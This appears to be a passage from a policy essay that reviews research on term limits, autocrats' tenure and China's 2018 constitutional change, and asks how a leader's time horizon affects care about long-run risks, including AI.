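| Second term, cannot run again | 100% | 60% |

In this made-up example, comparing first-term governors who can run again with those who can't shows that the prospect of re-election raises the chance of a good result by ten percentage points. Comparing first-term governors who can run again with second-term lame ducks would wrongly suggest that elections make governors worse, because the lame ducks do better even though none of them works hard.

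Alt and colleagues could make this comparison because many states had switched from one-term to two-term limits. Among governors in the same term, economic growth was higher and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower under those who could run again. Among governors equally able or unable to run again, those in their second term did better than those in their first. The two effects were of similar size. But a longer limit might also attract better candidates, which would make the effect of facing voters look larger than it is.

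### Corruption and effort

Olson's ruler has reason to take what he can when he knows he will soon leave office. Corruption by mayors is a small-scale version of this. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of Brazilian local governments and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not. Some of their comparisons are between mayors who barely won a second term and mayors who barely won their first and later won another. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, point out that these groups may still differ in honesty. The first group won its second election narrowly, while the second may have won it by a wide margin, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

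Fouirnaies and Hall compared each legislator's work in their last permitted term with the same legislator's earlier work. They collected about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes from 14 American states with term limits. They then compared this change with changes among colleagues in the same chamber who could still run.

| Measure | Overall average | Change in last term |
|---|---|---|
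| Floor votes missed | about 10% | 2.7 points more |
| Bills sponsored | 27.3 | 1.6 fewer |
| Committee responsibilities (1 for a member, 2 for a vice chair, 3 for a chair) | 3.8 | 0.3 lower |

On an index combining these measures, productivity fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Other versions of the analysis gave falls of 0.09 to 0.41 standard deviations, the largest coming from a comparison with legislators in New York and Texas who had served equally long but faced no limit. Part of the fall may not be the legislators' choice, because party leaders may give lame ducks fewer committee posts, but legislators have more control over whether they turn up to vote. The fall was larger where the limit barred legislators for life than where they could return after a term away. It was also larger in better-paid, more professional legislatures, where members have more to lose by leaving.

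In the Arkansas lottery, lame ducks' effort did not detectably fall, but the lottery included too few legislators to rule out changes of this size in bills and missed votes. Together, the two studies suggest that legislators in their last term do somewhat less of the work that voters and parties can see, but most keep working.

Fouirnaies and Hall found no systematic change in how liberal or conservative lame ducks were, or in their ratings by interest groups on issues such as guns, taxes and the environment. But their method can detect a change only if legislators tend to move in the same direction. If one Democrat had been hiding views to the left of his voters and another had been hiding views to the right, both could change their votes in their last term without changing the average. Fouirnaies and Hall also can't tell whether lame ducks spent the extra time on leisure or on helping constituents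 in less visible ways.

### Environmental spending in green and brown states

Of these studies, List and Sturm's *How Elections Matter* (2006) comes closest to a question about long-run harm. They argue that governors pay attention to environmental policy, even though most voters choose between candidates on other grounds, because a small group votes on nothing else. Some of these single-issue voters are "green" and want more environmental protection, while others are "brown" and want less. A governor who can run again has reason to please whichever group is larger in his state, even if he disagrees with it.

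Suppose half of all governors privately favour an environmental measure, and that a governor who can run again finds it worth hiding his views 60% of the time. In a green state, all the governors who favour the measure adopt it in their first term, and so do 60% of those who oppose it, so 80% adopt it in total. In a brown state, only 20% do. In a last term, nobody has a reason to pretend, and half of the governors adopt the measure in either state. The same term limit therefore lowers environmental protection in one place and raises it in the other. (This ignores the fact that green states will re-elect more green governors, an effect List and Sturm assume to be small.)

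How far a governor will pretend to share voters' views depends on how much it raises his chance of winning. If another term is worth 100 to him and pleasing green voters raises that chance by five percentage points, he will please them as long as his loss from going against his own views is less than 5. In an election he is almost certain to win, the same voters might add only one point, and he would accept a loss of no more than 1. Because the reward comes next term, a governor who discounts the future heavily will also pretend less. A governor who is patient about his own career will therefore follow voters more closely, even when they want him to ignore a distant danger.

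List and Sturm tested this on 48 states from 1970 to 2000. They measured state spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which averaged about $27 per person in 1982–84 dollars. They classed states as green by membership of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. Membership ranged from 0.25% of the population in Mississippi to just over 2% in Vermont. The table shows how much more or less lame ducks spent than governors who could run again, as a percentage of average spending.

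| States | All governors | Governors whose last election was very close |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | +3% | +6% |
| The eight greenest | −6% | −20% |
| The other 40 | +4% | +9% |

The gaps were smaller for more popular governors and disappeared for those who had won about 65% of the vote in green states and about 70% elsewhere. This fits the idea that politicians pretend mainly when they need the votes. Most of the change came from moving money within the budget, which may be easier than changing its total size. That would explain why these effects are so much larger than those on taxes.

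Lobbying doesn't explain the pattern well. In the 1998 governors' races in the eight green states, environmental groups gave candidates $26,856 in total, while electric utilities gave $837,122 and oil and gas companies gave $1,097,620. If donations had driven policy, governors in those states who could still run again would have had little reason to favour the environment.

The result for green states, though, rests on lame ducks from only four of the eight states. Maine and Oregon had term limits throughout these years, and California and Colorado adopted theirs only in 1990. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont had no limit that stopped a governor from running. When List and Sturm also classed Delaware and New Jersey as green, the estimated fall in very close races shrank from about 20% to about 7% and was no longer statistically significant. The increase under lame ducks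 in the other states is more secure, because it draws on many more governors and held up under every cutoff they tried.

Spending on parks and hunting is also only a rough proxy for protection against a distant harm, since much of it benefits current voters. Results were similar for health spending and for an index of what states' rules cost polluters. Effects on sulphur dioxide emissions were statistically clear only after 1975.

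Despite these weaknesses, the study is evidence against the idea that a last term simply makes leaders neglect the future. If it did, lame ducks should have cut environmental spending in every state, but they increased it in most.

### Close elections and power plants

Governors' own views might differ by party. Fredriksson, Wang and Mamun (2011), in *Are Politicians Office or Policy Motivated?*, looked for such a difference in the same spending data. States that elect Democrats differ in many ways from states that elect Republicans, so the study concentrated on close races. A state where the Democrat got 50.5% of the vote should be much like one where the Democrat got 49.5%, so which party won is nearly a matter of luck. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design.

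The governor's party made no detectable difference to the growth of environmental spending when the governor could run again. Among lame ducks, spending grew four to nine percentage points a year more slowly under Democrats than under Republicans. The gap remained even without governors who later ran for Congress, who might still have been courting voters. Fredriksson and colleagues conclude that governors mostly want to hold office and act on their own preferences only once they can no longer be re-elected.

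The parties diverge only in the last term, which supports the idea that elections had been holding governors to similar policies. It is harder to explain why Democrats, who have a reputation for caring more about the environment, were the ones who held back. They may have already raised spending to win votes and then slowed down. Fredriksson and colleagues estimated that, among governors who went on to serve a last term, spending had earlier grown 9.7 points a year faster under Democrats, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

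There is a similar gap in how power companies behave. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (Doyle, Di Maria and colleagues, 2016) examined spending on water pollution control at American power plants between 1985 and 2005. After close elections, plants spent less under term-limited Democratic governors than under term-limited Republican ones. The governor's party made no difference when the governor could run again. States also carried out fewer inspections under term-limited Democrats. Companies seem to have responded to inspections, since plants spent roughly 10% more on pollution control when inspections rose by 10%. Lower spending was associated with more chlorine in the water, and fewer inspections under term-limited Democrats were associated with more heat discharge.

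The gap came mainly from higher spending under Republicans in their last term, with a smaller and less certain fall under Democrats. Democrats abandoning the environment once voters could no longer punish them is therefore at most part of the explanation. The study does not fully confirm the earlier one, because it uses the same election data for many of the same governors. When Doyle and colleagues included elections with wider margins, the gap in pollution spending under lame ducks did not appear consistently.

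The inspections show that a leader can weaken or strengthen protection without passing a law. Inspections also had less effect on companies' spending when the governor was in his last term, perhaps because inspectors were more lenient. If a country regulated AI through laboratory inspections, a change in the leader's priorities could affect companies in the same way, even if the written rules stayed the same.

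### What voters reward

Whether freeing a leader from voters is dangerous depends on what voters want. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

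A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to wait for the flood and then send help, even if he expects to be in office when it comes. A longer term wouldn't remove that reason, because voters don't credit him for preventing damage. His last term does remove it, since he no longer needs votes, but he will then prepare only if he cares about the people at risk, his later reputation, or his own safety. Posner's politician may neglect the tsunami sirens in his first term because nobody will thank him for them, and in his last because the wave will probably come after he leaves office.

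Voters may not treat every danger this way. People can compare the relief they received with what they lost, because relief is visible and many disasters are familiar. After a catastrophe that killed most of the electorate, no leader could win votes by sending help, so waiting would bring no electoral reward. But voters who don't notice preparations for floods may not notice preparations for a danger they have never experienced.

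AI safety could also work like environmental policy in List and Sturm's model, where most voters are indifferent and a committed minority decides which way the governor leans. If that minority wants strict rules, a leader who can run again may adopt them without believing in them, and might drop them in a last term. If the minority works in the industry or fears losing jobs to a slowdown, a last term would free a worried leader to act. In both cases the leader's own view matters, and a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will not become more cautious in a last term.

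### National leaders

Presidents have more power over catastrophic risks than governors do, but there is less evidence on their last terms. *Electoral incentive dynamics, leaders' capability, and economic performance* (Shi 2024) used data on 135 countries from 1960 to 2010. It measured leaders' capability by how many of seven types of public role, such as minister, legislator or local governor, they had held before taking office. In democracies with term limits, economic growth was about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each additional type of role a leader had held. In a leader's last term, the difference was only about 0.4 points, or 55% smaller. The pattern did not appear in countries without elections.

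The estimates imply that in a last term, growth rises by about 0.8 points under a leader with one kind of experience, hardly changes under a leader with three, and falls by about 0.9 points under a leader with five. Shi thinks capable leaders try less hard when they cannot win another election, and he finds that their experience mattered most in the term just before the last. Another possible explanation is that they have already carried out their best ideas. Growth is also a doubtful measure of performance for this purpose, since a president who slowed the economy to avoid a catastrophe would appear to perform badly.

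Research on war suggests that voters can restrain leaders from taking dangerous risks. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi examined conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. Pairs of democracies were generally less likely to fight than other pairs of countries, but this was not true of democracies whose leaders faced a binding term limit. Conconi and colleagues argue that the fear of losing office keeps leaders out of wars, and that this restraint disappears when they can't be re-elected.

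Voters usually notice when their country goes to war, and many of them suffer for it. The prospect of re-election therefore usefully restrains leaders from going to war, but it also discourages them from investing in disaster preparedness such as flood defences. A last term removes both effects. Decisions about AI could resemble either case. Voters might punish a president who announced that he was handing control of weapons to an unreliable system, but they would have little chance to punish him for quietly shortening the tests on it.

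### Whether term limits help voters choose

Term limits can change who gets re-elected, as well as how a leader behaves once he can't run again. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a limit gives a leader less reason to hide his real views, because re-election would bring him only one more term. He is then more likely to act on those views while he can still run, and voters who dislike them can remove him. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off for this reason.

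Suppose a president must decide in his first term whether to back an AI safety law that voters want but he dislikes. Backing it lowers his payoff by 3, and each later term raises it by 2. Under a two-term limit, he can gain at most 2 by pretending to support the law, so he opposes it and voters learn where he stands. If he could expect three more terms, he would gain up to 6 and would back the law. Voters would then get the law, but they would also keep a president who might undermine it out of their sight.

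Despite this benefit, voters have to live with what the president does before they can replace him. That may be acceptable when a policy's damage builds up slowly, but a single careless term could cause a catastrophe. Voters also need to see what he is doing, and they can observe his position on a safety law far more easily than the thoroughness of a secret test.

A primer on term limits from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago objects that they also force out leaders whom voters have judged and want to keep. The governors' record suggests that this loss is real, since Alt and colleagues found that second-term governors did better than first-term governors with the same eligibility to run again. In their model, governors also work harder when there is no limit, because re-election can lead to many more terms. However, the study measured growth and public finances,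 and the ability to manage a budget is little evidence of how the governors whom voters kept would have handled a danger that voters could not see.

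## Cross-country data on how long autocrats rule

Olson predicted that autocrats are more careful when their hold on power is secure. Unlike governors and presidents in their last terms, autocrats have no legal date for leaving office. Researchers have therefore tested the prediction by comparing autocrats who have held power for different lengths of time, with conflicting results.

### Property rights under long-serving autocrats

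Clague and colleagues, including Olson, looked for signs that people feared confiscation, using six measures with data from 1969 to 1990. One was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of as cash, since people leave money in a bank only if they expect to get it back. Two were ratings of dangers such as expropriation and broken contracts, which private firms sell to foreign investors. The other three were bankers' opinion of whether the government would repay its debts, inflation, and the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates.

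Clague and colleagues first compared rulers with one another, allowing for income and the period in which each ruled. Rulers who lasted longer did better on all six measures, but only three of the differences were too large to attribute to chance. These comparisons could also reflect lasting features of the countries, since a deeply divided country might have both weak courts and rulers who lose power quickly. When they compared each country with itself at other times, every measure except the credit rating clearly improved the longer an autocrat had been in power. The table gives the estimated gains for the four measures with a fixed scale.

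| Measure | Scale | Gain from year 2 to year 10 | Gain from year 2 to year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money held in banks | 0–100% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Investment risk rating, first firm | 0–50 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Investment risk rating, second firm | 0–16 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Credit rating (could be chance) | 0–100 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The gains are fairly small. On the 50-point rating, autocracies scored about six points below democracies with similar incomes. An autocrat who stayed in power from his second year to his twenty-fifth would close about a fifth of that gap.

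Other results also fit Olson's theory. A democratic leader's years in office made little difference to property rights, as Olson would expect if courts protect property whoever is in charge. An autocrat's years in power mattered less where a legislature could partly restrain him. At the same income, autocrats in their second year did better than two-year-old democracies on four of the six measures. When both had lasted 25 years, democracies did better on four of the six. Countries that switched between the two systems during the period tended to have safer property rights under autocracy on three measures. Replacing a secure autocrat with a new democracy may therefore make property less safe for some years.

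### Slower growth as the years mount

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about long rule. Across 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009, they found that the longer a ruler had been in office, the slower the economy grew, the higher inflation was, and the less democratic the country's institutions were. The harm was greatest in young states and under single-party regimes, and it was about as large after the early 1990s as before.

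Houphouët-Boigny in Ivory Coast, Mobutu in Zaire, Gaddafi in Libya and Mugabe in Zimbabwe illustrate the pattern. Income per person held up or rose early in each reign, then fell steeply. Libya recovered somewhat thanks to oil, but its income per person in 2008 was still about a third of its mid-1960s level. Oil prices had also helped Gaddafi in the 1970s, so neither the rise nor the fall depended only on his policies.

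Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that an ageing ruler may start to plunder because he has few years left to enjoy the country's future output. Their other explanation is that he loses touch. Officials hide bad news from a ruler who can ruin them, and he knows this, so he stops trusting what they tell him. Over time he replaces independent colleagues with relatives and flatterers, and his decisions get worse.

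These explanations have different implications for catastrophic risk. If the problem is that a ruler has less and less time ahead of him, he would be more careful if he expected another twenty years in power. But if he is getting bad information, those years could make him worse, however much he cared about the future. For example, an engineer who found a dangerous fault in the government's most important AI system would have good reason not to report it to him.

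Other studies also count against long rule. Polishchuk and Syunyaev cite a 2010 finding by Besley and Ghatak that regimes with longer tenure tend to have less secure property rights, the opposite of what Clague and colleagues found. They also cite Besley and Kudamatsu (2008), who found that economically successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. Besley and Kudamatsu explain this by arguing that an autocrat performs better when a small group of powerful supporters can replace him.

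On the other side, there is evidence that politically unstable countries grow more slowly. But Polishchuk and Syunyaev point out that coups and revolutions disrupt an economy directly, so the slower growth doesn't show that a ruler governs better when he expects to stay.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since courts might improve while growth slows. That can't be the whole explanation, because Clague and colleagues found that inflation fell the longer an autocrat had been in power, while Papaioannou and van Zanden found that it rose. But their samples differed. Clague and colleagues included autocrats from other regions, such as Franco in Spain, but stopped in 1990 and left out most communist countries. Papaioannou and van Zanden's data run to 2009, so they cover the last years of Mobutu's rule and much more of Gaddafi's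 and Mugabe's.

Clague and colleagues also used the logarithm of years in power, which can capture policy that keeps improving or keeps getting worse, but not policy that improves and then declines. If most rulers' policies improve for ten years and then get worse, long rule could look beneficial in a sample with many rulers in their first decade and harmful in one with many in their third.

One would expect this kind of rise and fall if policy depends on how many years a ruler has left. The table follows an imaginary autocrat who takes power at 41. The chances are made up, and the last column treats them as constant from that point on.

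| Stage of his rule | Yearly chance of overthrow | Yearly chance of death | Expected remaining tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second year, aged 43 | 20% | 0.5% | about 5 years |
| 17th year, aged 58 | 5% | 1% | about 17 years |
| 42nd year, aged 83 | 5% | 10% | about 7 years |

The autocrat's time horizon more than triples as he becomes secure, then shrinks almost to where it started. A researcher who measured it by years served would wrongly conclude that it was longest when he was 83.

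Clague and colleagues think old age matters less than this suggests. A ruler who fears a coup can seize property to pay his soldiers, but money does little to postpone a natural death, so an old ruler has less reason to plunder than one who is about to be overthrown. However, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022) found that growth declines as autocrats age, according to Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple's *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (2025). A shorter horizon could explain this decline, but so could failing health or worse information.

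Comparisons by years served can also mislead because weak rulers tend to be overthrown early and drop out of the data. Suppose half of all new autocrats are skilled and face a 5% chance of overthrow every year, while the other half are unskilled and face a 40% chance. Each ruler's risk stays the same, but the average falls from 22.5% in the first year to about 8% in the sixth because by then about nine in ten survivors are skilled. If skilled rulers also protect property better, property rights will seem to improve with time in power even though no ruler changes his behaviour.

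To test this, Clague and colleagues added each autocrat's eventual total time in power as a rough indicator of his skill. Without it, five of the six measures in this version of the analysis clearly improved with his years in power so far. With it, three still did, and one of the investment ratings worsened, though possibly by chance. Total time in power had no clear effect of its own. Survivor selection therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, but allowing for it weakens the evidence.

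Good policy might also keep a ruler in power, rather than long tenure leading to good policy. If so, property rights should be more closely related to the ruler's tenure a year later than to his tenure a year earlier. Clague and colleagues found no clear difference, but an autocrat's tenure changes by only one year from one year to the next, so the comparison could easily miss reverse causation. They also predicted each autocrat's tenure from his age when he took power and his predecessor's tenure, but the results were very imprecise. Only the effect on inflation clearly supported the theory, and the effect on money held in banks clearly went against it.

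### Deaths in office and turnover

Leaders' natural deaths come closer to an experiment, because their timing has little to do with policy. Jones and Olken (2005), as described by Millemaci and colleagues, found that growth changed after autocrats died in office but not after democratic leaders did. This is good evidence that individual autocrats affect their economies, especially where little restrains them. It doesn't show that an autocrat who expects to rule longer will do better, since successors differ from the dead ruler in many ways besides how long they expect to rule.

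Polishchuk and Syunyaev also cite Besley and colleagues (2012), who found that instability caused by rulers' deaths and serious illnesses led to stronger limits on the executive, but not to any systematic extension of voting rights. This supports the argument that people who may soon lose power want rules to protect them afterwards. If this also applied to dangerous technology, an autocrat's illness might be a good moment for his allies to accept independent inspectors he would have refused when secure.

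Polishchuk and Syunyaev tested their version of the argument on 111 countries from 2000 to 2009. They measured turnover as the share of people with a veto over policy who left office each year, averaged over the previous two decades. In an autocracy, the ruler is usually the only such person. They compared turnover with business leaders' opinions of how well the country protected property and how independent its judges were.

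Polishchuk and Syunyaev found no clear relationship between turnover and property rights in a simple test. When they allowed for a curved relationship, property rights improved as turnover rose from zero to about 16% a year, then got worse. For a country with one dominant ruler, 16% would mean a new ruler about every six years. Going from no turnover to that level improved property rights by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest gain. The estimates include democracies as well as autocracies, so they can't be used to identify the best length of reign for a dictator, but moderate turnover does seem to be better than either rapid turnover or none. Polishchuk and Syunyaev mention that Campante and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern for corruption, which was lowest at moderate levels of turnover.

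### Heirs and ruling parties

A party or family may expect to rule long after its current leader has gone. Under Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, for example, each president served a single six-year term while the party governed for decades. Clague and colleagues therefore repeated their tests, this time treating rule as continuous when power passed peacefully within the same party, family or revolutionary council, as it did in about 30% of the changes of autocrat. They counted Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak in Egypt as one continuous group.

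Within countries, the group's time in power usually predicted property rights better than the leader's did. Going from two years to ten raised the credit rating by about 2.8 points for a group, compared with 0.9 for a leader, and this time the gain was statistically significant. Both investment ratings also rose more with the group's tenure than with the leader's. Inflation, however, was less closely linked to the group's tenure. On this evidence, a ruling party can give a country some of the benefits of a long horizon without keeping one leader in power.

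Papaioannou and van Zanden's results make this less certain. They found that long rule did especially serious damage in single-party regimes, although they had expected economies to decline least where a party shared power and most under military rulers and monarchs, whose power is personal. Many of the parties in their sample may have been little more than a leader's personal following, in which case their being classed as parties is little evidence of how far ahead anyone in them was looking.

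Olson thought that a ruler who planned to hand power to his son would have a longer horizon. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), as summarised by Millemaci and colleagues, found that economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, but only where there were few other limits on the leader's power. This suggests that a family's interest in the future matters most when little else restrains the ruler. However, hereditary leaders made up only 6.4% of the sample, and faster growth does not necessarily mean that they cared more about disasters.

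### Do autocrats govern for the long term?

Millemaci and colleagues tried to measure how far governments serve their citizens' long-term interests, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk than growth or inflation. They used data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, averaged by decade. Their index combines six scores from Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates countries' political institutions. Three of the scores rate whether leaders, when discussing major policies, give public reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The other three rate whether the government spends on public goods instead of favours for particular groups, and whether everyone can get good basic education and healthcare.

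The index combines the six scores using principal components analysis, a method that extracts what several measures have in common. It gives the scores nearly equal weight and captures about two-thirds of their variation.

Democracies were well ahead in every decade. The table shows the gap between stable democracies and all other countries, in standard deviations of the index. The second column adjusts for religion, legal history, geography and population density. The third adjusts for whichever of these factors are selected by LASSO, a statistical procedure.

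| Decade | No adjustment | All adjustments | Adjustments chosen by LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| 1970s | 1.78 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| 1980s | 1.73 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1990s | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 2000s | 1.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2010s | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The gap is large regardless of method. It exceeds 0.85 in every decade with all the adjustments, and in all but two decades with LASSO.

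Millemaci and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of democracy using two historical influences on it. Countries whose farmland suits irrigation tend to be more autocratic, and those with longer exposure to the medieval Church tend to be more democratic. The main version of this test gave even larger gaps. But irrigation and the Church could also affect schools and hospitals in ways unrelated to democracy, and Millemaci and colleagues advise against relying heavily on these results.

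#### What the index may be measuring

The adjustments do not account for income. Democracy may make countries richer, so adjusting for income could hide some of its benefits. But rich countries can afford better schools and clinics whatever their politics. When Millemaci and colleagues left out high-income countries, democracies stayed ahead of autocracies, but the averages imply that the gap shrank by about 40% for education and 30% for health. So at least part of democracies' lead on public services seems to come from the rich countries among them.

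The gap in respect for counterarguments shrank by only about 10%, but leaders in a democracy have to answer their critics, so a high score may just reflect that the country is a democracy. Millemaci and colleagues built a second index from the three scores for public spending, education and health. Most of their results held up, but this narrower index didn't predict public investment, and the original index's ability to do so was one of their main reasons for trusting it.

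That original test compared each country with itself over time. When a country's index rose by one point (a little over half a standard deviation), public investment was about half a percent of GDP higher in the next five-year period. This makes it unlikely that the index reflects only permanent differences in state capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes and carry out its plans. But capacity also changes, and a government that learned to collect taxes might improve its clinics and build more roads without caring more about the future.

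The index also doesn't distinguish how far ahead a government plans from whose welfare it cares about. Millemaci and colleagues described it as a measure of long-term orientation in an earlier version of their study, but changed the description for this reason. A dynasty that planned for the next fifty years but cared only about itself could score badly. They offer a similar explanation for Singapore's rank in the 2010s. It came twentieth, lower than its reputation for planning might suggest, though it was still the only autocracy in the top 20.

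#### Fast growth without benevolence

Some autocracies grow very fast and others collapse, so their growth rates vary nearly twice as much as those of democracies. But hardly any autocracies stand out on the index. A few should if the successes came from leaders who cared about their people's future, as supporters of strong rulers often claim. Whatever score one chooses, a larger share of democracies than autocracies exceeds it, even without the high-income countries.

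Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because growth suited the regime. This fits Olson's theory, which doesn't require the ruler to be benevolent. It also suggests that benevolence is a poor reason to expect caution from a ruler for life. But the study didn't compare long-serving autocrats with short-serving ones, so it doesn't show whether a longer reign would make a ruler more or less careful.

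### Climate and pollution

Climate change is a useful test of patience because countries pay to cut emissions now, while most of the benefit comes decades later. Some writers think autocrats are better placed to deal with it. Comerford and Dzido give the example of a 100-megawatt solar plant in Kazakhstan that took only two years from bidding to operation. In Washington state, by contrast, voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. But building a solar plant quickly is much easier than limiting fossil fuels, and these examples are better evidence of how fast autocrats can act than of how often they want to.

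Statistical studies mostly favour democracies, but the advantage is not robust. According to Comerford and Dzido's review, Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that democracies' emissions rise less as their incomes grow. Lv (2017) found that democracy reduces emissions only in countries above a certain income. Povitkina (2018) found that the difference between democracies and autocracies disappears after adjusting for corruption. If corruption is the real obstacle, an autocracy might do as well as an equally corrupt democracy. Millemaci and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on their index also tended to have better ratings for environmental policy, but they did not adjust for wealth in that comparison.

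These studies compare political systems but don't show whether a longer reign changes an autocrat's policy. Comerford and Dzido's model offers a way to separate the effect of the political system from that of the time horizon, because it gives democracies and autocracies the same horizon. By 2100, the democracy in the model invests 44% more than the poorer autocracy in polluting production and 53% more in clean production. When a country becomes more democratic, its emissions rise, but its clean investment rises proportionally more.

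The two governments nevertheless put the same price on pollution relative to the size of their economies. In the model, the best price for a unit of emissions is

output × (damage per unit of emissions) ÷ (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the weight the government gives to the next decade compared with this one. The price depends on *β* because emissions go on doing damage in every later decade. How much the government cares about its citizens does not appear in this formula, although it affects taxes and therefore output.

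Comerford and Dzido set *β* at 0.82, so both governments look far ahead. Their formula can be extended to a ruler who counts damage only while he expects to be in office. His *β* is then 0.82 multiplied by his chance of surviving another ten years.

| Yearly chance of losing office | Weight on the next decade (*β*) | Price on pollution, compared with a ruler certain to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 | 100% |
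| 5% | 0.49 | 35% |
| 25% | 0.05 | 19% |

Even a ruler who expects twenty more years in power would set only about a third of the price that a ruler certain to stay forever would set. A more secure ruler would therefore be more careful about climate damage, as Olson's theory predicts, but no real ruler could come close to the price in the top row. The model also overstates how careful the least secure ruler would be, because it works in ten-year steps and counts the first decade of damage in full, though he would probably lose power before that decade ends.

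## China since the end of presidential term limits in 2018

On 11 March 2018, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, removed the constitutional limit of two consecutive five-year terms for the president and vice-president. The vote was 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ends presidential term limits, but what other changes were made*. The change allows a comparison of the same ruler before and after a known date, whereas cross-country data compare rulers who differ in many ways besides how long they expect to rule. If the prospect of indefinite rule makes governments plan further ahead, the effect might be visible in China since then.

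### What the amendment changed

The presidency is largely ceremonial, according to Miller in *Only Socialism Can Save China; Only Xi Jinping Can Save Socialism*. The president signs laws but can't veto them, and he proclaims martial law only after the legislature has declared it. Xi Jinping's power comes from two other posts, general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither had a term limit in law. According to *Amendments to the Constitution Underline Xi’s Consolidation of Power*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, he could have kept both after 2022 and let somebody else be president, as Deng Xiaoping once did.

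Custom had limited how long party leaders served. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Communist Party Absorbs More of the State* (2018) dates the two-term norm to 2002, when Jiang Zemin retired as general secretary, though he kept the military post for two more years. Hu Jintao gave up both posts in 2012. By another custom, leaders aged 68 or over retired at the next party congress. Top leaders had respected this age limit through three transitions, according to Brookings' *Xi’s power grab gives a short-term boost with long-term ramifications*. Xi would be 69 at the 2022 congress, so both customs pointed to his retirement.

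Officials said the aim of removing the presidential term limit was consistency. Oman Observer's *China downplays lifting of presidential term limit* (2018) reported that a spokesman for the legislature said the change would align the presidency with the party and military posts. In Xinhua's *Constitutional Amendment Good for China's Enduring Peace, Stability* (2018), another official argued that more than twenty years of experience had shown the value of having one person hold all three. But the premier, the vice-premiers and the head of the legislature kept their two-term limits, and the same amendment set a term limit for the director of a new anti-corruption commission. Miller concludes that the purpose was to let Xi stay in office. She also cites an article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, which denied that the change meant life tenure.

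The amendment gave Xi little new power, but everyone could see from it that he probably meant to stay in office. Close observers may have guessed this already, because the party congress of October 2017 had not promoted anyone as his heir. That makes it harder to choose a date for comparing policy before and after the change.

In March 2018, Xi had about four and a half years left as party leader under the old customs. In the earlier worked model, a ruler with that long left would accept a one-year delay, but he would need nearly sixteen years to accept a four-year one. At 64, Xi's age at the time, a leader could imagine staying in power for sixteen more years, until 80, but at 73, Xi's age now, he would have to expect to rule until 89. Ending the limit may have greatly lengthened Xi's horizon at first, but age has been shortening it since.

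### From the amendment to the 2027 congress

Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022. The legislature unanimously elected him to a third term as president on 10 March 2023 (*2018 amendment to the Constitution of China*). The party's Central Committee met in October 2026 and scheduled the next party congress for the second half of 2027 (Xinhua, *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*, 2026).

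Most observers expect Xi to take a fourth term, and he has no obvious successor. He would be 74 when the term began, and it would run until 2032. Xulio Ríos, a China specialist, told the Spanish news agency EFE that the lack of an heir makes a fourth term more likely but not certain.

Other countries have also loosened presidential term limits. Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036, and El Salvador's legislature allowed indefinite presidential re-election in 2025.

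### How far ahead China plans

China set many of its long-range goals, including those for 2035 and 2049, before the 2018 amendment. The first three rows of the table come from Miller's history of party congresses.

| Goal | Announced | Due | Years ahead | Party leader at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruple GDP | 1982 | 2000 | 18 | Hu Yaobang, removed in 1987 |
| A more developed economy by the party's centenary | 1997 | 2021 | 24 | Jiang Zemin, retired in 2002 |
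| A modern, prosperous country by the state's centenary | 1997 | 2049 | 52 | Jiang Zemin |
| World leadership in AI | July 2017 | 2030 | 13 | Xi Jinping |
| Basic modernisation | October 2017 | 2035 | 18 | Xi Jinping |
| Carbon neutrality | September 2020 | 2060 | 40 | Xi Jinping |

A leader evidently doesn't need to expect decades in office to announce plans for decades ahead. Jiang set a goal for 2049 when he was over 70 and five years from retirement. Plans can also survive changes of leader. China met its goal of quadrupling GDP by 1997, ahead of schedule, although the party had removed two general secretaries while pursuing it. Clague and colleagues' results for ruling parties are consistent with this.

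Xi may already have been thinking of staying in office longer when he announced the 2035 goal. Miller reports that on 29 September 2017, a few weeks before the congress where Xi announced the goal, the party's Politburo appointed a group to draft the constitutional changes. But 2035 is halfway between 2021 and 2049, so any leader might have chosen it as an interim date.

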